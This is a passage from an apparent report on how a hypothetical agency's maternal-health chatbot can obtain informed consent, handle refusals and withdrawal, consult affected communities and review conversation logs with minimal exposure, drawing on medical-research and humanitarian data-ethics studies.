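For uses that rest on a legal basis other than consent, the agency does not need each user to pass the comprehension check. It still owes everyone an explanation, and it can test that explanation by questioning a random sample of users. If 70% of 400 users answer correctly, the true share is probably within five percentage points of that. The agency should draw a separate sample of people who cannot read, since they could understand almost nothing even when the overall average is good. It should play the notice again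 every couple of months and whenever the practice changes, which will also reach some of the people who share a phone or whose relatives set up the service for them.

### What 47,500 agreements are worth

Suppose the agency had used a written notice instead. Only 35,000 of its 50,000 users can read it. If 70% of those readers understand that staff may read their messages, that is 24,500 people. But 95% of all users tap "agree", so the agency records 47,500 consents. Even if everyone who understood the notice agreed, 23,000 of those consents, or 48%, would have come from people who did not know what they were permitting.

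The 70% figure might be too high. If the agency measured it with a yes-or-no question, half of the people who didn't know the answer would have guessed correctly. If *k* is the share of readers who know, the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives *k* = 0.4, so only 14,000 people would understand. This is a good reason to ask people to answer in their own words, even though marking their answers takes more work.

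Now suppose that the agency plays the spoken notice to everyone. If 60% answer the question about staff correctly the first time, and half of the rest do so after a second explanation, 40,000 people understand. Some of them will refuse. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, an overview of systematic reviews, cites one from 1998 which found that fewer people tended to consent when they were given more information and more time to reflect. If 85% of the 40,000 agree, the agency has 34,000 consents from people who knew that staff might read their messages, compared with at most 24,500 before. But the agreement rate would fall from 95% to 68%, and a manager who looked only at that rate might well ask for the old notice back.

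## Letting people refuse and withdraw

Even with the spoken notice, 16,000 of the invented line's 50,000 users do not give informed consent, because they either refuse or do not understand. They still need answers, but with a single "agree" button, the agency can only log everything about them or turn them away. It therefore has to separate the uses of the log and decide which ones people can refuse.

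### Splitting one button into separate choices

CHRIS, a health study of 13,393 adults in an Alpine valley in Italy, has asked for consent in parts since 2011. As Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, everyone who joins must agree to a few things, such as having their data stored, because the study could not run otherwise. If someone says no to one of these, a study assistant explains why it is necessary, and the person can still decline to join. Participants can choose whether to share data with outside researchers or be contacted again, and they can change their minds later.

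The US Federal Trade Commission separates uses of data in a similar way in its privacy rule for children's online services. In commentary quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025), it says that giving a child's data to third parties to train AI is "not integral" to a service and needs consent. Mondaq's *The FTC's Updated COPPA Rule* counts safety monitoring as integral and adds that operators must keep the two requests for consent separate.

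The invented line could divide its uses like this:

| Use of the conversation | Unless she says otherwise | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answering her question | On | She cannot use the chatbot, though the agency can delete the text afterwards |
| Scanning for danger signs | On | Nobody will notice a dangerous answer or call her |
| Staff checking a random sample | On | She gets the same answers |
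| Keeping a transcript for complaints | Off | A complaint is harder to investigate |
| Designing new features | Off | Nothing changes for her |
| Research by a university | Off | Nothing changes for her |
| Sharing with a company or training a model | Off | Nothing changes for her |

Refusing the scan mainly endangers the woman herself. An adult can reasonably take that risk after a warning, and the agency can reduce it by sending everyone fixed, clinician-checked text about the best-known danger signs. Refusing staff checks does her almost no harm, but the service becomes less safe for everyone if many people refuse.

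Each optional use needs its own question because people may accept one and refuse another. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) studied an Australian website where patients in a heart-genetics project chose who could reuse their data. Of the 91 people who registered, 82% allowed reuse by universities, 80% by non-profit organisations, 70% by government and 45% by companies. If a single button had covered all four, at most 45% could have genuinely agreed to it.

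But seven questions are too many for someone who has just asked about a headache, so the optional ones should come later, one at a time. In a Swiss study of a civic chatbot, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), people tried the chatbot first, then set how the researchers could use their questions, and then chose whether to donate them. People who already have their answer have less reason to fear that they will be denied it if they say no.

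### How defaults change the number who agree

Under opt-in, the agency can log or review a conversation only after the user agrees, while under opt-out it can do so until she objects. The difference matters because many people do neither, so their conversations are logged or reviewed only under opt-out.

The best evidence comes from a trial in South Australia, whose design Berry, Ryan and colleagues (2011) set out in *A randomised controlled trial to compare opt-in and opt-out parental consent*. They wrote to 1,129 mothers of new babies about linking vaccination records to hospital records to monitor vaccine safety. Half, chosen at random, had to reply to agree, and the other half had to reply to refuse. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a review by de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), reports that 21.3% of the opt-in group agreed, while 95.6% of the opt-out group counted as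 agreeing because they did not refuse. Since the groups were alike, the default decided the outcome for about three-quarters of the mothers. Berry's team also telephoned the households to ask what they had meant by replying or staying silent, which few organisations do.

A chatbot that asks for consent during a conversation will probably get more than 21% of people to opt in. Across the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues pooled, 57% agreed when researchers asked by post, 86% when someone asked aloud, and 90% when the request was part of registering for care. The studies differed in other ways too, but people are easier to reach at a reception desk than by post, and they may also find it harder to refuse there. Amos Doornbos writes in *Rights, Literacy, Control & Choice*, a paper on digital aid, that people often hand over their data without question because they fear losing assistance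 if they refuse. The 90% agreement rate at registration could therefore reflect willingness, convenience or fear.

People using chatbots also tend to keep the default settings. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, four opted out of sharing their chats for model training and five kept the default of sharing, most without giving a reason. One student said "I would opt out of this", then read the description and kept sharing. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out for training in 2025, that OpenAI and Microsoft also offered an opt-out, and that Google and Meta gave no clear way to refuse.

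For the invented line, opt-out suits staff checks because they need nearly everyone's conversations. Research and training should be opt-in, so that anyone who doesn't respond is treated as having refused.

### A mode that keeps no log

Some users will want the agency to keep nothing. The line could let them say "don't save this" at any point. It would then answer using only the current conversation and delete the text when the conversation ends, though it could still add one to a count of questions about benefits. The woman hiding a claim from her husband would probably choose this mode, but she needs to know that it does not erase the copies on her own phone or with the messaging company.

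Switching modes mid-conversation should be easy. Someone who begins with a question about money may realise she wants privacy only when she starts to write about her marriage.

### Asking again later

Dynamic consent lets people review and change their choices over time while the organisation keeps them informed about what it is doing. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes a cycle in which researchers report each new use and participants can then agree again, change their preferences or withdraw. In principle, this suits conversation logs well because people cannot foresee what they will write months later.

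Few people use the controls. On the Australian website, 35 of the 226 patients who heard about it at their appointment registered (15.5%), and 56 of those invited by email afterwards did (11.8%). Most of those who registered logged in only once. Haas and colleagues later emailed 50 people who had asked to know when researchers reused their data, and none of them logged back in. Nobody changed a choice during the study. In CHRIS, only 22 participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018, although those surveyed said they valued being able to.

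This could mean that people were content or that they had forgotten. Almost everyone in CHRIS (99.7%) had agreed to share coded data with research partners, which is plausible for people who had volunteered for a health study and visited its centre. The same figure would be much harder to believe on a benefits line, because its users came for help.

The invented line shouldn't depend on a website that many of its users cannot read. It can repeat the choices aloud when it replays the notice every couple of months, and ask again about research after the baby is born. The Government Digital Service similarly asks people who signed up to test its app once a year whether it may keep their data, according to the *GOV.UK app testing privacy notice*. If a user does not answer a renewal request, her consent to optional uses should lapse. The agency will lose some willing participants this way, but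 otherwise consent given in early pregnancy could last for years.

### What refusals hide from reviewers

Suppose that 60% of users agree to staff checks. Serious errors affect 1% of their conversations but 4% of the refusers', and both groups use the line equally often. Of the month's 200,000 conversations, reviewers can sample from 120,000, which contain 1,200 serious errors. The other 80,000 contain 3,200. Reviewers will report an error rate of about 1%, but the true rate is

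0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%,

or 4,400 serious errors a month. Nearly three-quarters of them are in conversations that staff may not read.

A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the 1% estimate more precise. The measured rate can also exaggerate the effect of repairs. If the agency halves the errors only among people who agreed, the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the true rate falls only from 2.2% to 1.9%.

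The opt-out default greatly reduces the problem. If objectors accounted for 5% of conversations and had the same 4% error rate, reviewers would find an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.2% across all conversations.

### Consent bias in medical records

Medical researchers call this distortion consent bias, and they have measured it by comparing patients who let researchers use their records with those who don't. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies covering 161,604 eligible patients, of whom 66.9% consented. The two groups often differed in age, sex, income or health, but not in a consistent direction. The people who consented were sicker in some studies and healthier in others. An agency therefore can't correct its figures by assuming that people who refuse always fare worse.

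Later work has found a clearer social pattern. In de Man and colleagues' review, people who opted in tended to be better educated and better off. In the Australian vaccine trial, mothers with a degree were over three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. In the opt-out group, there was no significant difference by education or income.

Geneva's university hospitals wrote to 44,819 former patients to ask permission to use their records. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) reports that 23% signed, 6% refused and 64% did not reply. Among those who got the letter and did not refuse, 29% of French speakers signed, compared with 21% of people who spoke one of the other languages the form was available in and 15% of people whose language was not available. A chatbot is likely to answer worst in the languages it handles least, so the people who get the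 most errors could also be missing from the sample. But the patients who signed were sicker than those who did not reply, so a low response rate does not always hide the worst cases.

Requiring consent can change a study's results as well as the mix of people in it. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, followed 2,202 American veterans having a first prostate biopsy. The 56% who gave written consent to a related study had cancer less often than the rest (58% against 69%). A study of only those who consented would have reported a cancer rate of 58%, instead of the 63% found among all the men. However, the consent form also asked for blood and a questionnaire, so some men may have declined because they didn't want to give blood.

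*The impact of requiring patient authorization* (1998) studied 15,997 American patients and found that only 3.6% refused to let researchers use their records. Refusal was most common among patients who came about mental health, trauma or eye care. Indecision was most common among women who came for pregnancy care, a pattern particularly relevant to the invented line.

Kho and colleagues also warn against confusing people who refuse with people who were never asked. De Man and colleagues cite a New Zealand breast-cancer register in which 13% of the women without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who consented. But hospitals may never have asked some of the women without recorded consent. A chatbot should record "refused", "did not answer" and "not asked" separately, because the agency can fix a failure to ask.

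Evidence from chatbot users is thinner and mixed. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who did not. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that the 425 people who uploaded their history from Prolific, a paid research platform, used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not, with roughly one conversation every four days. But the researchers already had ChatGPT data on everyone in both groups, so the people least willing to share were probably missing.

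### Ways to check without reading refusers' messages

The simplest remedy is to keep anonymous counts for everyone. Kho and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot get a waiver of consent collect a minimum set of facts on all eligible patients, then compare those who consent with those who do not. A chatbot could count conversations by language and topic, and how often it fails to answer, without keeping any text.

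Such counts can sometimes correct the error rate. Suppose the chatbot makes serious errors in 0.5% of conversations in the main language and 5.5% of those in a minority language. The minority language accounts for 10% of the agreeing users' conversations and 70% of the refusers', which produces the 1% and 4% rates above. Reviewers can measure the 0.5% and 5.5% rates from the conversations they are allowed to read. If the counts show that 34% of all conversations are in the minority language, reviewers can calculate the correct overall rate as 0.66 × 0.5% + 0.34 × 5.5% = 2.2%. This works only if language explains the whole difference between the two groups' error rates. If refusers also ask harder questions, the corrected figure will still be too low.

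A second approach is compulsory minimal review, in which the agency checks a little of everyone's data whether or not they agree. Researchers often argue for waiving consent to avoid biased results, a reason listed in the review *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* British patients interviewed for *Let's get the best quality research we can* all said they would agree to a review of their records if asked. They split evenly over whether researchers could go ahead without asking, and after hearing about selection bias, one preferred to "avoid the issue of going for consent".

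The argument is weaker for chatbot logs. American ethics boards can waive consent only if, among other things, the research poses no more than minimal risk, and letting a stranger read someone's account of a violent husband may not meet that condition. The invented line has also promised people that they can refuse staff checks. A fair compromise would be to have software grade each answer during the conversation, then keep the grade and delete the text. The agency would have to disclose this and exempt anyone who chose the mode that keeps no log. Software will miss some errors, so staff should test it on conversations they are allowed to read.

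The agency can also pay test users who speak the languages and live in the districts where refusals are common. They would ask the chatbot realistic questions and agree to let staff read the full conversations. Test users can't know what refusers ask, though the topic counts would help. They may also describe an invented problem more clearly than a frightened person would describe a real one.

### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

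When someone withdraws, she may want the agency to stop collecting her messages, to delete those it has, or to undo what it has already done with them. The agency can always do the first and usually the second, but seldom the third.

Withdrawing consent from GOV.UK Chat could be confusing. Clearing a chat left the copy on the servers, and testers had to email the Government Digital Service to withdraw consent. On withdrawal, the October 2025 notice mentioned only leaving the test and deleting "statistics" about use. The notice also gave people a right to ask for erasure once there was no longer a justification for using their data. Since consent was the justification, someone who withdrew it would have had a strong case for deletion before the 12-month retention period ended, but few users would work that out. Freelance Informer reported that this period outlasted the test.

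*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends making withdrawal as accessible as the original consent. If a user of the invented line can agree by saying "yes", she should be able to withdraw by saying "stop" or "delete", without having to write an email. The line should then tell her what has been deleted and when any remaining copies will be.

When someone withdraws her consent, the agency will not be able to remove all of her data. If her conversation was one of 900 about maternity benefit last month, the total can stay at 900, because nobody can learn anything about her from it. The agency cannot recall a quotation once people have downloaded the report containing it, so it should publish paraphrases or invented examples instead. If a company has trained a model on her messages, deleting them does not remove their influence from the model. The company can leave them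 out of the next version, but it would have to retrain the current one to be sure of removing their influence.

Anonymity can also prevent withdrawal. Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gave researchers their ChatGPT histories and could leave the study at any time. But the researchers warned in the consent form that they could not delete a history once it was donated, because they kept no link between it and the person. The invented line's monthly sample has the same problem because it carries no names or codes.

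A delay before each irreversible step gives people time to withdraw. Half of the CHRIS participants who changed a choice did so within 18 days. If the agency waited 30 days before sending a conversation to a university or using it in a training run, it could still honour most early changes of mind. For the agency's own checks, waiting a week before removing the code would be more practical.

### Shared phones, children and relatives who type

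All these choices assume that the agency knows who is making them. On the invented line, 12,500 people share a phone, and the system recognises only the number. The Engine Room warns that a chatbot may not be viable where people share SIM cards. If the agency goes ahead, a refusal from a shared phone should apply to everyone who uses it, while consent to an optional use should cover only one conversation. Some willing users will have to consent repeatedly, but nobody's messages will be sent to a university because someone else using the phone agreed.

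The line should never read out earlier messages or choices on a shared phone. A husband who asks for a copy of "my conversations" from his wife's number could get all of hers, so the agency should confirm who is asking before it sends anything. Deletion is safer to allow without this check, although a husband could delete evidence his wife needs for a complaint.

GDS says in its notice for GOV.UK Chat that it does not intentionally collect data about under-13s, but a maternal-health line cannot simply tell children to stay away, because pregnant teenagers will use it. Asking for a parent's permission could reveal the pregnancy, and asking everyone's age would add another sensitive fact to the log. If a user says or clearly implies that she is under 18, the line should still answer her and scan for danger, but turn off all optional uses of her conversation.

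Many adults rely on someone else to operate the phone. Doornbos suggests that aid agencies ask who helps people when they get stuck, since a grandchild may be reading the messages. A helper can pass on a question but should not agree to research for someone else. In de Man and colleagues' review, relatives and other representatives in opt-in studies agreed about as often as people deciding for themselves (82% against 85%), but similar rates do not show that each representative chose as the patient would have. When a man writes that his sister is bleeding, the service should help her at once and not use the conversation for anything optional until she can answer for herself, perhaps in a voice message.

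### Signs of a sham choice

An agency can offer all these options and still make refusal nearly impossible. An auditor should look for the following signs:

- Almost nobody refuses. This is a reason to investigate, not proof, since only about 3% refused in some medical studies. The auditor can reverse the default for a small random group, as Berry's team did, and see whether agreement collapses.
- Refusing ends the chat, slows the answers or sends the user to a worse service.
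- Saying yes takes one tap while saying no takes several. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* gives the example of an opt-out form behind eight steps.
- The chatbot keeps asking people who said no, but never asks people who said yes whether they have changed their minds.
- Another button overrides the refusal. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, Anthropic's users who gave an answer a thumbs up or down shared the conversation even if they had opted out of training.
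- Staff get into trouble when people refuse. Doornbos reports that auditors dislike anonymous aid because it makes double claims harder to rule out, so frontline workers need an assurance that nobody will accuse them of fraud for respecting a refusal.
- The stored data do not change. The auditor can refuse on a test phone, send a distinctive sentence, and search the agency's and vendors' systems for it a week later.

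## Consulting the community and asking its permission

An agency can count conversations by language and topic to estimate how well it serves people who refuse logging. But those counts can harm people, including those who refused logging or have never used the chatbot. Individual choice gives them little protection, because their neighbours' questions can reveal something about them.

### Harm from logs without names

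Suppose the invented line receives 900 questions in a month, all in one minority language, from people who lack the papers they need to claim a benefit, and 700 of the questions come from two neighbourhoods. The agency has removed every name and phone number from its table, but police who obtained it would still know which streets to search. They would know this even if a third of the users there had refused logging, which might reduce the count from 700 to about 470.

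Group harm is harm to people as members of a group, and the usual precautions can miss it. Suppose a public-service chatbot gets about five questions a month about abortion from most districts and 60 from one. Statistical offices often hide very small counts because a count of two or three can point to particular people. Applying that rule here would hide the fives and publish the 60, the figure that could bring protesters to the district's clinic.

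Data can also harm a group by leaving it out. The Berkman Klein Center's *How the Networked Age is Changing Humanitarian Disasters* reports an example from Nathaniel Raymond, a researcher on technology in humanitarian crises. During Hurricane Katrina, people used mobile phones to ask for help, and white communities, where more people had phones, received more aid than communities of colour. On the invented line, women who share a phone may ask fewer questions, so an agency that assigned nurses by the number of questions would send these women too few.

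Dropping the district from the counts would prevent much of this harm, and the agency could still use language and topic to correct its error rate. But a local clinic might need to know that questions about heavy bleeding have doubled nearby. An impact assessment should describe both this benefit and the harm, and residents can often judge the danger better than officials in the capital.

### The Signal Code

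Humanitarian researchers use the term "demographically identifiable information" for data that can expose a group. In a 2016 book chapter, Raymond used it for data that let someone classify, locate or track people by features such as ethnicity, religion, health or place, whether or not anyone is named.

A year later he and his colleagues at Harvard included it in a proposed set of rights for people in crises. Greenwood, Howarth and colleagues, in *The Signal Code*, list five, which they derive from existing human rights law and research ethics:

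- to get, produce and share information during a crisis
- to be protected from harm that data or technology may cause
- to have their data kept private and secure
- to have a say in how others collect and use it, which the code calls "data agency"
- to have false data corrected and to obtain redress for harm

Data agency also covers group data, but more weakly. People have a right to informed consent for the use of data that identifies them personally. For group data, they have a right to be reasonably informed, and aid agencies should always try to let them comment on how the agencies will use it. Greenwood and colleagues call this "informed participation". Under the code, a neighbourhood could comment on a map of the questions its residents ask, but it would have no clear right to stop the agency from making one.

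The right to redress also extends to groups, so a population might be able to have data erased after negligence led to a "group data breach". But somebody would have to make that claim for the neighbourhood. Nobody enforces the code, which its writers offered as the start of a debate.

### Consultation, permission and control

In a consultation, the agency asks people what they think and then makes the decision itself. Community permission is agreement by a group or its representatives, in addition to the consent of individuals, so the group can refuse. Under community control, the group decides what data anyone may collect about it and who may use that data, and it may also hold the data.

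Whether researchers should ask a community's permission as well as consulting it depends partly on the community, as Weijer and the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (2000). They proposed identifying the features of communities that matter for research, sorting communities into types, and working out which features a community must have for each protection to work. They concluded that researchers should both consult some communities and seek their consent, that they need only consult others, and that some communities need no added protection. A tribe with a recognised council can give or withhold permission. Researchers can consult people with diabetes through patients' groups, but no council can decide for everyone with the disease.

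The *International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans* (2016), written by the international body CIOMS, call for researchers to involve communities early and throughout a study, including in designing the consent process. Researchers and the community should agree in advance who has the final say in unresolved disputes. The community may not insist on changes that would make the study scientifically worthless, but the researchers may have to abandon the study if the two sides cannot agree.

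A village chief can keep researchers out of the village, but under the guidelines a leader's permission never replaces an individual's consent.

### Asking permission for malaria research in Mali

One of the first detailed accounts of asking a community's permission comes from a malaria vaccine site in Mali. Diallo (2005), in *Community permission for medical research in developing countries*, describes six steps:

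1. Study the community.
2. Hold an introductory meeting with its leaders.
3. Hold formal meetings with them.
4. Visit leaders personally.
5. Meet traditional health practitioners.
6. Treat permission as something that can change, not as a single event.

Nyika, Chilengi and colleagues (2010), in *Engaging diverse communities participating in clinical trials*, describe this kind of approach in later Malian trials. The trial teams first informed officials at six levels, from the health ministry down to the mayor. They then met the village chief by appointment at his home, together with village leaders, local officials and ordinary residents. The chief's translator put the researchers' explanation into the local language, and people asked questions throughout. The chief then gave his permission, and the researchers and leaders organised another meeting that included the heads of families.

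The researchers in Burkina Faso gave people more time. They met the chief and his elders, then held repeated meetings with smaller groups of villagers until people seemed to understand and accept the study. The chief gave his permission only after this, at a ceremony with food and dancing.

Diallo found that seeking the community's permission helped with individual consent, because people began to learn about the study before anyone asked them to join. Nyika and colleagues report something similar from Gabon, where most volunteers had been to a community meeting and already knew what the consent discussion would cover.

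The Malian centre ran ten early malaria vaccine trials this way and kept track of at least 95% of participants. Trust could explain this, but people may also have stayed for the medical care or because leaving was awkward once the chief had spoken in favour. Nyika and colleagues had an interest in how this was interpreted, since they included staff of the trials' sponsor and researchers from the trial sites.

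An agency can copy the order of these steps, so that people learn about the logging from a midwife or a local radio station before they hear a recorded request for consent, but it can't hold a meeting outside a chief's house for 50,000 scattered users.

### Indigenous peoples who set their own terms

Signed individual consent forms can fail to protect a group. Between 1990 and 1994, roughly 100 of the 650 members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. They hoped the research would lead to a cure for diabetes, which was common in the tribe, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. In 2003, they learned that researchers had also used the samples for other studies. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia lists schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding among the subjects, all highly taboo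 for the Havasupai.

*DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (Couzin-Frankel, 2010) reports that some tribe members had signed forms allowing broad use of their blood. But a finding about inbreeding describes the whole tribe, including the about 550 people who gave no blood. Those people would have had no say even if every donor had given perfect consent.

The university settled in April 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 tribe members. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, note that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to later, unrelated studies. A federal judge had earlier dismissed several of the claims, including the one about informed consent, so the case does not show that the university broke the law. But it damaged trust beyond that tribe. *NAM* (2012), a report on the aftermath, says that the university returned 151 samples and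 that some other tribes wanted to stop cooperating with genetic research institutions.

An agency could repeat the mistake with chatbot conversations. Users might agree to "research on maternal health", and a university might then publish a finding that women from one ethnic group ask most often about violent husbands. The finding would also reflect on women in that group who had never messaged the chatbot.

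The San of southern Africa responded to a long history of such research by writing their own rules. *The San Code of Ethics*, a page from the San heritage centre !Khwa ttu, reports that their leaders had concluded that most of the research was neither requested nor useful. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the rules, asked researchers to "come through the door, not the window". The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) asks for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care. Researchers must follow a process that the San Council manages, from designing the idea together to approving the project and its publications.

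The San also set out penalties for breaking the code. They can refuse to work with the researchers' institution, and in extreme cases they might publish the researchers' names in a "black book". An aid agency's users seldom have this kind of power, because they need the agency more than it needs any one of them.

Two sets of principles for Indigenous data go further towards giving communities control. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, can access it wherever it is held, and ideally holds it itself. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019, in response to a push for open data whose advocates said little about the people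 the data described.

Community control of chatbot data makes most sense for counts and research results. If a community's own council held the full conversations, a woman's messages about her husband could reach people who know him. The council could instead decide who may use figures about its people, while health staff under a duty of confidentiality keep the conversations.

### Who can speak for the users

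Leaders may not speak for the people most at risk. The woman hiding a benefit claim could not safely explain her worries in front of the village chief, and a meeting of heads of families might include her husband. CIOMS tells researchers to seek out women's views when all the community leaders are men. Nyika and colleagues report that women at the Malian meetings were able to express their views freely, "contrary to expectations". This is encouraging, but it is the researchers' own judgment of how free the women felt at meetings the researchers had come to address.

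The obvious remedy is to hold separate meetings for women, led by women, and to keep what they say from the leaders. Each user must also be able to refuse, whatever her leaders agreed to. The agency should be equally wary of a leader who says no, because a chief who vetoed staff checks would leave the women of his village with unchecked advice.

Displaced people may have no accepted representatives. People in a camp can come from many places, and their former leaders may have stayed behind or be the people they fled from. A camp committee is convenient to consult, but it may owe its position to the agency or to an armed group. The agency should ask through several channels, such as clinics, women's groups, voice messages and meetings in each language, and compare the answers. If only one group objects to a map of its questions, the agency should leave that group off the map, since the other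 groups do not bear the risk.

People who use a messaging line may not be a community in the ordinary sense. They message the same number, but most will never know who else uses it, which is a good reason not to treat anyone as able to give permission for all of them. But users can be harmed as a group without being a community, because anyone holding the data can sort them into groups such as "women in the northern district" even if those women have never met.

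Users have no way to discuss the logging together, but the agency can provide one. A user panel is a group of users who meet regularly to question and advise the service. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to reflect the wider public, that hears experts, deliberates for several days and makes recommendations. Panel members will know more about the service and jurors have less reason to fear losing it, but neither group can consent for anyone else.

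### What citizens' juries have said about records

The closest match to chatbot logs is the free text in medical records, where doctors write down what patients tell them. Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Should free text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, put that question to a British citizens' jury of 18 people over three days. The jurors favoured sharing medical data for research but were more cautious about free text than about structured data such as test results. They preferred to have computers extract information from the text, and they wanted patients to know how their data would be used and have a clear way to opt out.

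In 2023, two Australian juries of 20 people each supported sharing records from general practitioners (GPs) for research, with an opt-out (Braunack-Mayer, Green and colleagues, *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research*). The Sydney jury unanimously recommended that GPs be able to withhold their free-text notes. In Melbourne, 18 of the 20 jurors wanted an independent body to audit data security every six months, and the other two were unsure.

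These juries produced conditions specific enough for an agency to act on, which a survey asking whether people "support data sharing" would not have done. But the process may push people towards agreement. In two earlier British juries on health records, 17 of the 34 jurors became more willing to share the data for public benefit, and only two became less willing. They may have learned how useful the research was, or they may have spent several days listening mostly to people who wanted the data. An agency should let critics choose some of the speakers to reduce the risk of a one-sided hearing.

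The Sydney jurors themselves recognised another limit and asked for further research with people whom sharing could seriously harm, including people affected by domestic violence. One juror said they could not decide for those groups because "we don't live in their shoes". A jury deciding how to log the messages of frightened pregnant women would face the same limit. OneLondon, a health-data partnership, tried to address this by including seldom-heard and vulnerable communities in its own deliberation, according to its *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data*.

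NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that, across three British juries, only 6% of jurors wanted to leave the decision to the minister or organisation responsible for the project. Most wanted an independent body of experts and lay people to review it. The juries met about a year into the pandemic, after the sharing had begun. Laverty (2024), in *The power and promise of transparency*, says there had been little public consultation before the government changed the rules. An emergency can excuse some delay, but an agency that spends months planning a chatbot has time to consult the public first.

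### A consultation for the invented line

The agency could start by visiting local leaders, midwives and women's groups, as the Malian researchers did, to explain the logging and learn what worries people. It should do this before it signs a contract with a software vendor, while changes are still cheap.

The agency then needs a panel. Choosing 24 users at random would be fair in one sense, but if 5% of users speak a minority language, there is a 29% chance (0.95^24) that the panel would include none of them. Even if it included one or two, the other members could outvote them. The agency could instead choose 12 members at random and reserve three places each for people who cannot read, people who share a phone, people with no other way to reach the service, and speakers of the minority language.

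Being on the panel could expose a woman as a user of the line. The agency should therefore recruit through clinics as well as the line, and invite anyone who might need the service, so that attending a meeting reveals little. Members should be able to take part by voice from a safe phone, in their own language, and they should be paid. Each Australian juror got 690 Australian dollars and a $100 gift card for travel, and poor users need compensation for their time at least as much.

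Panel members would discuss invented conversations and mock-up tables, never real messages. The agency could ask them, "Who would be in danger if this table were in the newspaper?", which people can answer without knowing about databases. It could also ask a random sample of users one or two questions aloud to find out whether the panel's views are unusual.

The panel needs to know which decisions it can change. Its powers might look like this:

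| Decision | What the panel can do |
|---|---|
| Wording and timing of the spoken notice | Change them, as long as the notice stays true |
| Staff checks and scanning for danger signs | Propose changes; an outside reviewer settles disputes |
| How long to keep transcripts for complaints | Shorten the period |
| Counts by district or ethnic group | Veto collecting or publishing them |
| Research, sharing with companies and training models | Veto any project |

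The panel can veto secondary uses, such as research, because the service works without them. If it allows a research project, each user still decides whether to share her conversations with the researchers. The panel can't veto safety checks because stopping them could endanger users who never had a vote.

Panel members from a group at risk should have their own veto over data about that group. Suppose a university asks for the number of questions about domestic violence, broken down by district and language. Most of the panel may see no problem, while the three minority-language speakers expect newspapers to use the figures against their community. Their objection should be enough to block the request, and the agency could offer a single national figure instead.

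The agency should ask the panel to renew its permission every year, and ask again before any new use. Annual renewal has a precedent in Dielmo, a Senegalese village that has hosted malaria research since 1990. Its residents meet each year to renew their approval, according to *Risk Factors for Plasmodium falciparum Gametocyte Positivity in a Longitudinal Cohort*.

People also need to hear what came of their advice. The San Code describes researchers' failure to give promised feedback as a frequent form of disrespect. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* (Chokshi, Thera and colleagues, 2007) describes how a vaccine team in Mali held an assembly to hear volunteers' views of how the trial had gone, then presented early results in plain language at a public ceremony. A ceremony would reveal who uses a maternal-health line, so the agency running one could use local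 radio and a short recording on the line instead. The recording could say, "You told us that 90 days was too long. We now delete complaint transcripts after 60." It should also explain which requests the agency turned down and why.

### Signs that the consultation was for display

Some signs are visible early, such as if the agency signed its contracts before it asked anyone, chose only members who depend on it for a salary, or has no budget for acting on the advice. Nyika and colleagues describe better practice by the International HapMap Consortium, which studied human genetic variation. It budgeted for community engagement before it collected samples, and its community advisory board kept receiving money after the project ended.

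Secrecy is another warning sign. The Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026) announced in June 2026 that senior leaders would help with the British government's digital identity scheme. The following month, a minister confirmed that the scheme's advisory group would not publish its minutes and declined to answer questions about its budget or how it chose members. According to The News International's *UK confirms digital ID watchdog will operate in ‘secret’, sparking backlash* (2026), the group will help decide what data the scheme collects, who can see it and how long to keep it. Members may speak more frankly in private, and the government may well take their advice, but the public cannot tell whether it does.

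The hypothetical agency could publish the panel's recommendations and its own replies without naming panel members. It should also publish the logging plan as it stood before the first meeting. If the final plan is identical and the agency gave no reasons in its replies, the panel probably had no influence.

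## Reading the conversations with the least exposure

After the consultation, the hypothetical agency has a published plan that says which conversations staff may check, but it still has to decide how they will check them. The checks need real text, and some of that text will be about violent husbands and lost pregnancies.

### A review procedure in seven steps

When the scan for danger signs flags a message, a nurse reads it in its original form. For routine checks on accuracy, the agency can expose much less:

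1. Remove identifiers. Software makes a copy of the conversation and replaces names, phone numbers and addresses with labels such as "[name]". Readers see only the copy.
2. Draw the sample. The agency leaves out everyone who objected, then picks about 100 conversations a day at random, or 3,000 a month.
3. Replace the phone number with a random code. A manager who does not read conversations keeps the list that links codes to numbers, and deletes each entry after a week.
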